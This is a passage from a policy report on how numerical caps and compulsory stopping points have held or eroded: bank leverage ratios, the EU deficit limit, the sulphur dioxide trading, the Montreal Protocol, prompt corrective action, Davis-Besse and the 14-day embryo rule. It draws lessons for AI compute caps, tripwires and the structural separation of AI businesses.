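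| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | $40 | 0% | $0 |
| Home mortgages | $40 | 50% | $20 |
| Business loans | $20 | 100% | $20 |
| Total | $100 | | $40 |

The bank's capital is 12.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, which sounds much safer than a leverage ratio of 5 percent. If the mortgages are really as risky as the business loans, the risk-weighted total should be $60, and the ratio drops to 8.3 percent. The leverage ratio is 5 percent either way because it doesn't use an estimate of risk.

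Regulators use both risk-based measures and a leverage ratio for this reason. The three main US bank regulators (the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC) write in *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025) that experience has shown risk-based measures alone may not leave banks with enough capital to absorb losses. A leverage ratio limits the damage when banks or regulators underestimate a risk, and it reduces the reward for gaming a risk model, as some German banks did.

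The United States already had a simple leverage ratio when the 2007–09 financial crisis began. In 2013 regulators added a supplementary ratio for large banks, which also counts some commitments that are not on a bank's balance sheet, and set the minimum at 3 percent. The following year they set higher levels for the largest banking groups: 5 percent for the parent company and 6 percent for its insured banks. A parent that fell to 5 percent or below faced limits on dividends and bonuses that tightened as the shortfall grew.

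### Haldane's case for simplicity

Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, argued that bank regulators should use simple rules, as a dog does when it catches a frisbee. The dog knows no physics, but it reaches the right place by running so that the angle at which it looks up at the frisbee stays roughly constant. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, and his colleague Vasileios Madouros objected that regulators were responding to the financial crisis with more of the thinking that had produced it. International capital rules had grown from 30 pages in 1988 to more than 600 after the crisis.

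Haldane and Madouros's argument is partly statistical. A model with thousands of settings can fit past losses closely and still predict badly, because it has also fitted the accidents of that history. Banking crises are rare, so there is little data to correct the model. They checked this against about 100 large banks and found that leverage ratios at the end of 2006 helped to predict which banks would fail in the crisis, while risk-based ratios did not reliably do so.

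One crisis is limited evidence, and this one began with mortgage securities whose risk weights were badly wrong. In research that the American regulators cite, Arturo Estrella and two colleagues studied earlier US bank failures. They found that simple ratios predicted failure about as well as risk-based ones over one or two years, but that risk-based ratios did better over longer periods. The comparison with the dog is also incomplete because a bank, unlike a frisbee, can respond to a leverage limit by buying riskier assets.

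### How the American ratio loosened

Suppose the bank in the table must also have capital of at least 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets. That rule requires $3.20, but a 5 percent leverage ratio requires $5, so the leverage ratio is the binding limit. If the bank sells $20 of government bonds and lends the money to businesses, the risk-based requirement rises to $4.80. That is still below $5, so the bank can take much more risk without adding capital.

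American regulators worried most about the effect on the market for US government bonds, known as Treasuries. In March 2020 investors rushed to sell Treasuries, and dealers, many of which belong to large banks, were reluctant to buy more. On 1 April the Federal Reserve let parent companies leave Treasuries and deposits at the central bank out of the supplementary ratio for a year. In May regulators offered insured banks similar treatment, but banks that accepted it had to get approval before paying dividends. In the example, leaving out the $40 of bonds would lower the required capital from $5 to $3.

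Both exclusions expired on schedule on 31 March 2021, so an emergency exemption does not always become permanent. But regulators later said that wanting to avoid such temporary measures was a reason to lower the requirement itself.

They did so in November 2025. Under the new rule, which took effect in April 2026, a parent company needs the 3 percent minimum plus half of its surcharge, an extra capital requirement for banks whose failure could endanger the financial system. The same formula applies to insured banks, but the amount added to the minimum is capped at 1 percent. A group with a 2 percent surcharge therefore needs 4 percent at both levels, down from 5 percent at the parent and 6 percent at the bank.

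The regulators mainly argued that the leverage ratio should be a backstop to the risk-based rules. Hill (2025), the FDIC's acting chairman, gave the same reason in *Final Rule to Modify the Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio*. Supporters of the change added that the supply of Treasuries and central bank deposits had grown faster than regulators expected in 2014. Banks had come to hold more safe assets, so the same percentage had become more restrictive.

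The Federal Reserve approved the rule by five votes to two, according to American Banker's *Regulators finalize revised leverage rule for big banks*. Michael Barr, who dissented, put the reduction in required capital at $219 billion, or 28 percent, for the insured banks in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* (2025). The reduction for parent companies was only 1.4 percent because risk-based rules still limited them. Barr doubted that the Treasury market would benefit, since most of the freed capital was in insured banks while most Treasury dealing takes place in separate securities firms. He expected much of the money freed at the parent companies to go to shareholders. He also warned that a weaker backstop gives banks more reason to game their risk-based requirements.

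The other dissenter, Lisa Cook (2025), objected in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* to the loss of capital at insured banks. Kugler (2025) had opposed the June draft in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Proposal* but was inclined to support a change confined to parent companies. Some supporters wanted to go further. Miran (2025) voted for the rule but said in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* that regulators should consider permanently excluding Treasuries and central bank reserves from the ratio.

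Regulators had a real problem to solve, and a 4 percent leverage ratio would address it. The bank in the example would need $0.80 more capital to replace $20 of bonds with business loans, so the rules would again discourage the switch. But if the bank switched anyway, its requirement would rise only from $4 to $4.80, leaving it with riskier assets and less capital than the old rule required. Raising the risk-based requirement from 8 to 13 percent would also have made the leverage ratio a backstop, without reducing capital, and one commenter proposed a change of this kind. The regulators instead chose to lower the leverage ratio, a change that nearly all the large banks and trade associations supported. A community banks' association objected that it would favour the largest banks.

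### Europe's 3 percent limit

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 limits each European Union government's yearly budget deficit to 3 percent of gross domestic product. French officials had come up with the figure in 1981, without any basis in economic theory, when President François Mitterrand wanted a simple rule for his own budget. The treaty's negotiators feared that excessive borrowing by one government could harm every country that shared the euro.

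The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 set out how the EU would enforce its deficit limit. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reports a breach, and the national finance ministers vote on how to respond. Penalties could reach 0.5 percent of GDP a year. Germany had pressed hardest for the pact, but by 2003 Germany and France had both exceeded the limit for two years in a row.

In November 2003 the Commission asked the ministers to take the last step before sanctions. France and Germany could each vote on the other's case, though not on their own. The proposals failed to win the necessary majority, and the ministers suspended both procedures. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the suspension in 2004 because the ministers had not followed the pact's rules, but it could not make them vote for sanctions.

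The EU then added more exceptions to its deficit rules. In 2005 governments widened the definition of a downturn that could excuse a breach and gave countries more time to correct breaches. In 2015 the Commission allowed more room for public investment and economic reforms. The EU suspended the normal adjustment requirements during the pandemic and did not fully restore them until 2024. In 2025 it let more than a dozen governments spend up to 1.5 percent of GDP a year on extra defence without penalty.

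Governments tightened enforcement once, in 2011, by making a fine proposed by the Commission take effect unless a large majority of ministers votes against it. But when Spain and Portugal became the first to face such fines, in 2016, the Commission recommended setting them at zero. No government paid a fine for an excessive deficit in the pact's first 25 years.

Compliance has been poor. *Bunching at 3 Percent* (Caselli and Wingender, 2018) reports that only 11 of the EU's 27 members met both the deficit limit and a separate debt limit in 2008. A database compiled by staff of the European Fiscal Board, an advisory body, puts compliance with the EU's main budget rules since 1998 at roughly half.

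The deficit limit still seems to have changed what governments did. Caselli and Wingender compared budgets from 1970 to 2017 that were subject to the limit with budgets that were not, giving more weight to countries and years that resembled those adopting it. Budget balances under the limit were better by 1.5 percent of GDP on average, and the improvement was about twice as large among the governments with the highest deficits. Some governments with large surpluses may have let them shrink a little, though that effect was not statistically significant.

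The limit also worked as what Caselli and Wingender call a "magnet". About 20 percent more of the observations lay in a range around the limit than they would have expected without it, and over four-fifths of the extra observations came from countries that would otherwise have had larger deficits. The range is wide, however, from a deficit of about 4.5 percent to a surplus of 3.5 percent. Many countries also accepted the limit when they joined the EU, so separating its effect from that of membership requires assuming that membership itself made little difference.

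The pattern resembles the one in Gujarat, where the dirtiest factories cut their pollution but few more met the legal limit. Under pressure from the Commission, a government might cut its deficit from 7 percent to 4 percent. It would still be in breach, but it would have borrowed much less than it otherwise would have.

### The sulphur dioxide cap

Sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants causes acid rain. In 1990 Congress ordered plants to cut these emissions in two phases, starting with the 263 dirtiest generating units in 1995. From 2000, a national cap of 8.95 million tons a year, about half the 1980 level, applied to some 3,200 units.

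The government gave each plant a number of permits, called allowances, each good for one ton of emissions. A plant that emitted less than its permits covered could sell the spare ones or save them for later years, and a plant that emitted more had to buy some. If cutting a ton cost one plant $100 and another $500, the first could cut an extra ton and sell the spare permit to the second for $300. Each plant would be $200 better off than if it had made its own cut, and total emissions would be the same.

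Enforcement left little room for dispute. Monitors in the plants measured emissions continuously, and the law set a fine of $2,000, adjusted for inflation, for each ton emitted without a permit. At the government's 2004 auction a permit cost $273, so a plant that was 1,000 tons short could buy permits for $273,000 or pay more than $2 million in fines. Operators owe the fine even if the government does not demand it. The US Environmental Protection Agency set it at $5,200 a ton for 2026 (EPA, 2025). Indexing the fine prevents the policy drift that Hacker described.

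In *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) found nearly complete compliance with the cap on power plants' sulfur dioxide emissions. Emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though the plants generated 25 percent more electricity from coal. Emissions dropped to the level of the long-term cap in 2007. EPA's *Program Compliance and Market Activity* reports complete compliance in 2022.

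The cap was cheap to meet, partly through luck. Congress had deregulated railways years earlier, which made it much cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to eastern plants. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to this change and the rest to the cap. Permit trading also lowered costs, because a plant could switch coal, install equipment or buy permits, whichever cost least. Schmalensee and Stavins report savings of 15 to 90 percent compared with rules that prescribed how plants should cut emissions.

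The cap's later history is less impressive. The law gave the agency no power to tighten it, even after researchers found that fine particles formed from sulphur dioxide were far more dangerous to human health than was known in 1990. Regulators imposed stricter limits through other rules, and plants no longer needed the national permits, whose price fell from over $1,200 in 2005 to $0.56 in 2012. Coal plants' emissions rose by 18 percent in 2025, to 705,000 tons, according to SEJ's *Air Pollution Spikes As Trump Doubles Down On Coal Power*, but that is still less than a tenth of the 1990 law's cap. Full compliance today is therefore weak evidence of how well the cap would hold under pressure. The years when plants had to spend money to meet it are better evidence.

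### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve the production and consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to eliminate these chemicals, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Members have now phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-damaging chemicals that the treaty controls.

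A few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could make the substitutes too. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted regulation for years, but in 1986 it began to support an international limit. A company that developed an expensive substitute alone would have lost customers to cheaper CFCs. Once every producer faced the same limit, the substitutes had a guaranteed market.

The treaty also made staying outside costly. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members and, later, exporting CFCs to them. They also restricted imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Without these rules, a factory could have moved to a non-member country and sold to everyone else. From 1991, richer members paid into a fund that covered developing countries' extra costs, which removed another reason to refuse. Every UN member has joined.

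Measurement relied mainly on governments' own reports of how much they produced, imported and exported. But anyone with the right instruments can sample the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Reported production was close to zero, so someone was making it illegally. Other researchers traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up enforcement, and emissions soon fell sharply.

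The treaty has no automatic fines like those for sulphur dioxide. When Russia missed the 1996 deadline, other members negotiated a timetable with it, and donors helped pay to close its CFC factories. Flexibility weakened this limit less than it weakened Europe's deficit limit because demand for CFCs was falling anyway, and a country that left the treaty would have faced the trade restrictions.

### Why some caps held

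The four caps differed in several ways that could explain their different results.

| Cap | Measurement | Enforcement | Cost of complying | Room for outsiders to undercut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US leverage ratio | Banks' accounts, checked by supervisors | Regulators who can also change the number | Disputed, and higher as safe assets grow | Some, through foreign banks and lenders that are not banks |
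| EU deficit limit | Governments' own accounts, checked by the EU | Ministers from the governments bound by the limit | Higher taxes or lower spending | Little |
| US sulphur dioxide cap | Continuous monitors | A fine fixed by law | Lower than expected | Little, since the cap covered almost all fossil-fuel plants |
| Montreal Protocol | National reports and independent air samples | Negotiation, aid and trade restrictions | Low once substitutes were available | Little, because of the trade restrictions |

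Good measurement helps expose violations. Greece's government raised its estimate of the 2009 deficit from 3.7 percent of GDP to 12.5 percent in a single revision, whereas the operator of a power plant with a continuous emissions monitor would have struggled to hide an overrun of that size for long. But measurement cannot stop officials from changing a limit. American regulators lowered the leverage requirement for banks even though supervisors could calculate every bank's ratio.

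The deficit limit was the only one of the four that let potential offenders vote on penalties. A minister who voted to fine France in 2003 might have needed French support a year later. The sulphur dioxide law avoided this problem by setting the fine in advance, so no official had to decide whether a particular company deserved it.

Low compliance costs may matter more than any of this. Both caps that held became cheap to meet, which reduced the pressure to weaken them. This was partly because of their design, since permit trading rewarded cheap reductions and a worldwide limit made substitutes profitable. Cheap rail transport also lowered costs, but that was luck. A cap on training computation might be harder to sustain if developers find no comparably cheap way to keep improving their models within it.

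Numerical limits may be harder to adopt and maintain when compliance costs more, as with greenhouse gases. In 2010 the US Senate abandoned a bill that would have capped carbon dioxide with tradable permits, as the 1990 law had done for sulphur dioxide. Schmalensee and Stavins blame growing political polarisation as well as arguments about cost. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set numerical limits on rich countries' emissions but did not restrict trade with countries that stayed out. The United States never ratified it, and Canada, which was far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw.

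## Compulsory stopping points in banking, nuclear power and embryo research

A power company that ran short of sulphur dioxide permits could pay the fine and keep generating, but a tripwire requires the activity itself to stop, which can cost far more. Three older tripwires have applied that requirement in different ways: an American law that makes regulators close failing banks, the safety conditions in a nuclear plant's licence, and the rule that scientists may grow a human embryo for no more than 14 days.

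### Why Congress stopped trusting bank regulators to act

Savings and loan associations were American lenders that took deposits and made home loans, often at interest rates fixed for 30 years. When rates rose sharply around 1980, they had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned, and hundreds became insolvent. Regulators had the power to close them, but the federal deposit insurance fund did not have enough money to repay all the depositors. So regulators lowered capital requirements, loosened accounting rules and let many insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover.

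Delays in closing insolvent lenders gave their owners a reason to gamble. Suppose a lender owes its depositors $100 and has assets worth $97. If regulators close it, the insurance fund pays $3 and the owners get nothing. If it stays open, the owners can make a risky loan with an even chance of gaining $10 or losing $14. The loan loses $2 on average, but the owners keep $7 if it succeeds and lose nothing more if it fails. The insurance fund's expected cost rises from $3 to $8.50.

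Political pressure added to the delay. In 1987 five US senators met regulators about their examination of Lincoln Savings, whose owner, Charles Keating, had given generously to the senators' campaigns and causes. The government did not seize Lincoln until 1989, and its failure cost about $3 billion. The savings and loan crisis cost taxpayers roughly $124 billion in total.

Regulators of ordinary banks were also slow to act. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 banks struggling to meet capital requirements. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) found that regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with the banks. In about half the cases, informal action fixed neither the shortage of capital nor its causes. In 37 of the 72, regulators could and should have done more. GAO recommended a "tripwire system" that would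 tie forceful action to specific unsafe practices.

Later in 1991, Congress passed a version of this called prompt corrective action, but tied it mainly to capital. The table gives the leverage ratios that applied when GAO reviewed the system in 2011. Banks also had to meet risk-based requirements, and failing any one of them dropped a bank into a lower category.

| Category | Capital as a share of assets | Main consequence |
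|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% or more | Limits on deposits obtained through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Less than 4% | A plan to restore capital, and limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Less than 3% | At least one further measure, such as a forced sale of shares or the dismissal of managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | 2% or less, on a stricter definition of capital | Closure, normally within 90 days |

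Regulators can choose another course at the last stage, but only if they document why it would work better and the FDIC, the deposit insurer, agrees. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* lets them set the last threshold above 2 percent of assets but not below. The figure in the FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2024), a manual for its staff, is still 2 percent. By contrast, the Federal Reserve could itself raise its cap on securities revenue.

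### A trigger that worked late

The financial crisis was the law's first severe test. Between the start of 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). Of the 569, 270 failed, and all of those failures caused losses to the insurance fund, which the law was meant to prevent. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without first falling below the capital thresholds, with a median loss of 29.1 percent. After GAO adjusted for differences in the banks' financial condition, the rule appeared to reduce losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

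The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's internal watchdog, concluded that regulators had applied the law appropriately but that a trigger based on capital had inherent limits. A bank's capital falls only when the bank records a loss, and borrowers usually stop paying well before that. At the end of 2007, bad loans made up 3.2 percent of assets at banks that later failed, mostly in 2009 and 2010, and 1 percent at healthy ones. Nearly half the banks that failed after going through the process had been undercapitalized for six months or less.

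GAO reviewed 252 of the failures and found that regulators had put more than four-fifths of these banks on a watch list within the two years before they failed, typically 631 days ahead. Regulators could choose how to respond to a bank on the list, and in many cases they took no enforcement action or acted only in the last days before the capital trigger or the failure itself. The same agencies that closed banks when the law required it therefore hesitated when they had discretion. This is partly because a bank with almost no capital is an easier case, whereas some banks on a watch list recover.

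Prompt corrective action did have benefits that don't appear in a comparison of failed banks. Officials told GAO that it helped state regulators close banks despite pressure to keep them open, and that 90 days' notice gave the FDIC time to find buyers, who then bid more. Banks also held extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, which may have kept some from failing.

GAO recommended that regulators consider earlier triggers, such as ones based on the quality of a bank's loans or how much it lends to a single industry. The regulators generally agreed. Twelve years later, GAO's *Bank Regulation*, a preliminary review of the March 2023 bank failures, noted that the regulators had considered such triggers but had not added any.

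### Silicon Valley Bank

One of those failures was Silicon Valley Bank, which held the deposits of many American technology start-ups. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low. Rates then rose by more than four percentage points in a year. A ten-year bond that pays $1.50 a year and returns $100 at the end is worth only about $80 once new bonds pay 4 percent. A bank that has to sell the bond at that point loses about $20, although it would have received the full $100 by holding it for ten years.

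American accounting rules let a bank that intends to keep a bond until it matures record it at roughly what it paid. The Congressional Research Service's *Banks' Unrealized Losses, Part 2* cites an estimate by the FDIC's Travis Hill that such bonds accounted for 85 percent of the losses on Silicon Valley Bank's securities. Most of the remaining losses were on bonds that the bank might sell. The bank could also leave those losses out of its regulatory capital, because regulators let all but the largest banks opt out of counting them, as the service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* explains. Its capital therefore looked normal compared with similar banks' and was well above the level for the top category.

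On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March, although it had not triggered prompt corrective action.

At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had about $16 billion of equity, $212 billion of assets, and roughly $15 billion of unrecorded losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity. Subtracting those losses leaves about $1 billion of equity, or 0.5 percent of assets, far below the 2 percent line. A trigger based on market prices would have called for closure while depositors were still calm. It might also have closed banks that were in no danger, because a bank whose depositors stay can wait for its bonds to mature, and its low-interest deposits become more valuable when interest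 rates rise. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors were unusually likely to leave because most of their money was above the FDIC's $250,000 insurance limit, a risk that even an accurate measure of capital would not have shown.

The economist Paul Kupiec (2023) put more of the blame on the regulators. In testimony to the Senate, he criticised the Federal Reserve's lack of zeal in enforcing prompt corrective action and saw no evidence that the FDIC had pushed back. The law lets regulators treat a bank as if it were in a lower category if they judge its condition unsafe. GAO found that supervisors in San Francisco downgraded the bank in June 2022 and began work on an enforcement action in August, but had not finished when the bank failed seven months later. That again suggests that officials act more slowly when the decision is left to them.

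The government then relaxed a different limit. The Treasury Secretary invoked an exception for threats to the whole financial system, which allowed the FDIC to protect every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, including uninsured ones, according to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025). Shareholders still lost their investment, but large depositors kept their money. They might have watched their banks more closely if they had expected losses.

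### The reactor that ran six weeks longer

The licence of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio set a limit as precise as the one for banks. It allowed no leak through the steel boundary that holds the reactor's cooling water. If anyone identified such a leak, the plant had to shut down completely within 30 hours.

The top of the reactor vessel was a steel lid about six inches thick, with 69 tubes, called nozzles, passing through it to hold the control rods that stop the nuclear reaction. Early in 2001 inspectors at another plant found cracks running around nozzles of this kind. If a crack went all the way round, the nozzle could shoot out of the lid and let the cooling water escape. In August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of the 12 reactors most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December, which required a shutdown, or explain why they could safely wait.

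By mid-November, only Davis-Besse had not agreed to an acceptable inspection date. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the plant refuelled at the end of March. Inspections had found cracks at all six of the other operating reactors from the same manufacturer, and FirstEnergy itself estimated later that month that between one and nine nozzles at Davis-Besse were leaking. The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of the year. The director of the reactor office wrote in his covering memorandum that running the plant past that date without an inspection was "unacceptable".

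On 27 November a senior NRC manager telephoned FirstEnergy's president, told him about the draft order, and asked whether the company could offer anything that would make it unnecessary. The company offered to shut the reactor down on 16 February, run it slightly cooler until then, and take extra precautions in case of an accident. A dozen or more NRC staff met the next day. In a first vote, three favoured the order over the offer. In a second, they agreed unanimously that a nozzle failure or other serious safety event was not likely before 16 February. The NRC accepted the offer.

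FirstEnergy shut the reactor down as promised and found cracks in five nozzles. It also unexpectedly found that acid in the leaking water had eaten a pineapple-sized hole in the lid, leaving only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold back the cooling water. The corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. Workers had seen acid deposits on the lid during earlier shutdowns and come to treat them as routine, a case of what Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. According to a 2004 GAO report, the NRC preliminarily estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

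### How much the owner's costs counted

Hubert Bell, the NRC's Inspector General, investigated the decision in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002). He concluded that a desire to lessen the financial impact on FirstEnergy had largely driven the delay. The company had told officials what it would cost to shut down for an inspection and then again a few months later to refuel. It had also raised concerns about Ohio's winter electricity supply, a shortage of inspection equipment and the extra radiation inspectors would receive.

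Officials openly considered costs, since reducing unnecessary burdens on companies was one of the NRC's formal goals. Competition had also shifted more of those costs to owners. Before states began deregulating electricity in the 1990s, a company could pass most of the cost of a forced shutdown on to its customers, but by 2001 shareholders bore more of it.

Bell's other main criticism concerned how much proof NRC staff required. The NRC may act whenever it lacks "reasonable assurance" that a plant is safe, but many staff told his investigators that they would not act without proof of a violation. The only way to prove a leak was to shut the reactor down and look. Some officials also worried about a court challenge, although the company's president had told the director that the plant would stop voluntarily if the NRC's experts remained unconvinced.

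The commissioners rejected most of this. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, called the findings unfair and misleading, except for the criticism that the staff had been slow to document their reasons. He wrote that the August request had expressly allowed companies to justify a later date, that the staff had considered costs only after agreeing that there was no significant safety concern, and that the cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted. He also argued that it was wrong to judge the decision by the corrosion, because nobody at the NRC had known about it.

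Meserve is right about hindsight, and the prediction about the cracks was a good one. His appeal to the staff's unanimity is weaker, because the unanimous vote was the second one, on a narrower question. The NRC first asked whether anyone could show that the plant was safe, and ended by asking whether anyone expected an accident within about eleven weeks. It also did not finish writing down its safety reasoning until a year after the decision. Bell found no analysis from the time of how much the company's precautions would reduce the risk.

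The date had become hard to defend. The staff had chosen 31 December because it gave companies five months to prepare, and aides to the commissioners asked why a reactor that was safe on that day would be dangerous on 5 January. There was no good answer, but the same would have been true of any other date.

In its 28 years, the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, in 1987, after inspectors found control room staff asleep. GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance for such decisions, and the NRC replied that its existing guidance was enough. The long shutdown and repairs had cost FirstEnergy about $640 million by March 2004. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million in 2005, less than 1 percent of that sum.

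### Fourteen days

In 1984 a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists be allowed to study human embryos in the laboratory for up to 14 days after fertilisation. At about 15 days a line of cells called the primitive streak appears and marks out the future axis of the body. Until then the embryo can still split into twins and has not begun to form a nervous system. Some members of the committee opposed all such research, so the limit was a compromise. Parliament made it law in 1990, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison.

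For decades nobody could have broken the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory, because the embryos rarely survived much beyond a week, the point at which they would normally attach to the womb. Its perfect record in those years is therefore little evidence of its strength.

In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York used new culture methods to grow human embryos for 12 to 13 days, and ended the experiments because of the 14-day limit. No federal law required the New York team to stop. It was following scientific guidelines, so even a voluntary limit was effective for a time. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories and journals follow, kept its ban on going past 14 days when it revised them that year.

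In May 2021 the society replaced the ban, a bright-line rule, with a standard that set no numerical limit. It called for public discussion and said that a specialised review could consider longer experiments case by case where the public broadly supported them and the law allowed them.

Critics could reasonably call this erosion. The society dropped the limit five years after researchers came close to reaching it, and members of the profession that stood to gain wrote the new guideline. Nothing about a 14-day embryo had changed between 1984 and 2021. People who disliked embryo research had tolerated it partly because it would stop at a fixed point, and they now had reason to expect any new limit to move too.

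Supporters of revision argue that nobody in 1984 knew what research the limit would prevent. The body's basic plan forms in the third and fourth weeks, when some birth defects and miscarriages also begin, and scientists have had very little material from that period to study. Insoo Hyun, Amy Wilkerson and Josephine Johnston argued in *Revisit the 14-day rule* (2016) that the limit had always been a public policy tool for allowing research while respecting people who objected to it, and had never marked the moment when an embryo acquires moral status. On that view, the limit should change when the balance of benefits and objections changes. The society also made its change openly and told scientists to obey national law.

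People seldom learn what a limit prevents until they reach it, and learning this is a legitimate reason to reconsider the limit. The timing alone therefore does not prove bad faith. The lack of a new numerical limit is harder to defend. A 28-day limit would have let scientists study most of the period they wanted to study while keeping a clear stopping point for everyone.

The 14-day limit remains law in Britain, Canada, Australia, Spain and several other countries, so the society's decision did not immediately change what scientists there could do. Britain's fertility regulator recommended in 2024 that the government extend the limit to 28 days, a change only Parliament can make. Germany bans all research that destroys embryos. The United States has no federal time limit, but Congress bars federal funding for such research.

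Some of the research now falls outside the limit. In 2023 researchers used stem cells to build structures that resemble a human embryo of about 14 days, without an egg or sperm. British law does not treat these models as embryos, so the 14-day limit does not apply to them. Australia's licensing committee had decided in 2021 that an earlier model did count as an embryo. Edward Kane described banks getting around regulation in a similar way, though most researchers here also wanted to avoid the ethical objections to using embryos.

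### Proof, delay and false alarms

The triggers that worked could be checked while the activity continued. A bank's accounts and an embryo's age are available during that time, but nobody could confirm a leak at Davis-Besse until the reactor had stopped. The difference was not in the precision of the wording, since "no leakage" is as clear as "2 percent" or "14 days". A trigger that can be confirmed only after stopping leads to argument, because the company can truthfully say that nobody has shown the condition to be met. An AI tripwire has the same problem if a dangerous ability shows up only in tests that the developer has not yet run.

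One remedy is to treat uncertainty as a reason to stop. The NRC did this in its August request when it told owners to inspect or justify the delay, but its staff came to feel that they had to prove the danger themselves. Prompt corrective action follows the principle more closely, because an undercapitalized bank that fails to submit an acceptable plan on time faces the same measures as a bank in the next category down, even if its capital has not fallen further.

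Conditions that are hard to dispute also tend to be met late, as the bank failures showed, while early signs raise more false alarms. Suppose 30 banks out of 1,000 are going to fail, and a warning sign flags 24 of them along with a tenth of the healthy ones. About 80 percent of the 121 flagged banks would be sound. No legislature would order regulators to close them all, but it might well require all 121 to stop paying dividends until they had raised capital or shown that they didn't need to. An early trigger can therefore be automatic if the action it requires is mild enough to impose on companies that turn out to be safe, with the order to stop reserved for a later, more certain trigger. That works only if enough time passes between the two triggers, and Silicon Valley Bank closed less than two days after announcing its losses.

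Stopping was also harder in some of these fields than in others. Regulators who closed a bank could point to a statute that left them little choice, but the NRC's officials had to decide for themselves to impose a large loss on a company that was on the telephone offering alternatives. Scientists who ended their experiments on day 13 gave up knowledge and perhaps prestige, but hardly any revenue. The embryo limit is therefore the least useful of the three for predicting how well a tripwire would hold in a commercial race.

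## Separating AI businesses, and OpenAI's nonprofit control and profit cap

No country appears to have enacted a structural separation for frontier AI developers, so the evidence on AI consists of proposals and the record of one company, OpenAI. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and capped investors' returns in 2019. The nonprofit still controls the company, which has since removed the cap.

### What a law could separate

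*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing (renting out data centres), models and applications. When someone asks ChatGPT a question, the application uses an OpenAI model, which runs in Microsoft's data centres on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made. A law could separate any of these layers.

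Narechania and Sitaraman's most prominent suggestion is to separate cloud computing from models and applications. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the cloud business, and Google also trains frontier models. When chips are scarce, Google could serve its own researchers first and make a rival wait or pay more. A separate cloud company would sell computing power to everyone, as a utility sells electricity. The main drawback is that Google would lose the benefits of designing its chips, data centres and models to work together. Narechania and Sitaraman would let regulators keep chips and cloud in one company if that proved more effective.

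Separating models from applications would address a different conflict. A developer that sells access to its models while competing with its customers through its own products can see which of their ideas succeed and copy them. But OpenAI would have to give up ChatGPT, which brings in much of its revenue and lets the company see how people use its models.

A law could also take safety decisions away from commercial managers, who may gain from releasing a model they ought to hold back. No company would have to sell a business. However, the new decision-makers would know less about the models than the staff who built them, and would depend on those staff for information.

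### The case for separation

The general case for separating businesses comes from Lina Khan's *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), which argues that dominant online platforms have a conflict of interest when they compete with businesses that depend on them. Amazon, for example, runs a marketplace and sells its own goods there. American law had dealt with similar conflicts in railways, banking, television and telephone service by separating the businesses, and Khan wanted to revive that approach. She later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency.

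A separation is easier to enforce than a rule about conduct because, as Narechania and Sitaraman point out, a company violates a separation rule simply by being in the forbidden business. If the law instead let Google keep both businesses and required it to treat all cloud customers equally, regulators would have to inspect its prices and practices. Customers might also be afraid to complain about a supplier they need. Narechania and Sitaraman still see a use for equal-treatment rules after a separation, because an independent cloud company could overcharge some customers.

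The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, offers a longer list of measures in *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*. They include barring cloud companies from the market for AI models, making the largest technology companies sell their cloud businesses, keeping model developers out of other AI markets, and barring chip designers from investing in AI developers. The last measure would affect Nvidia.

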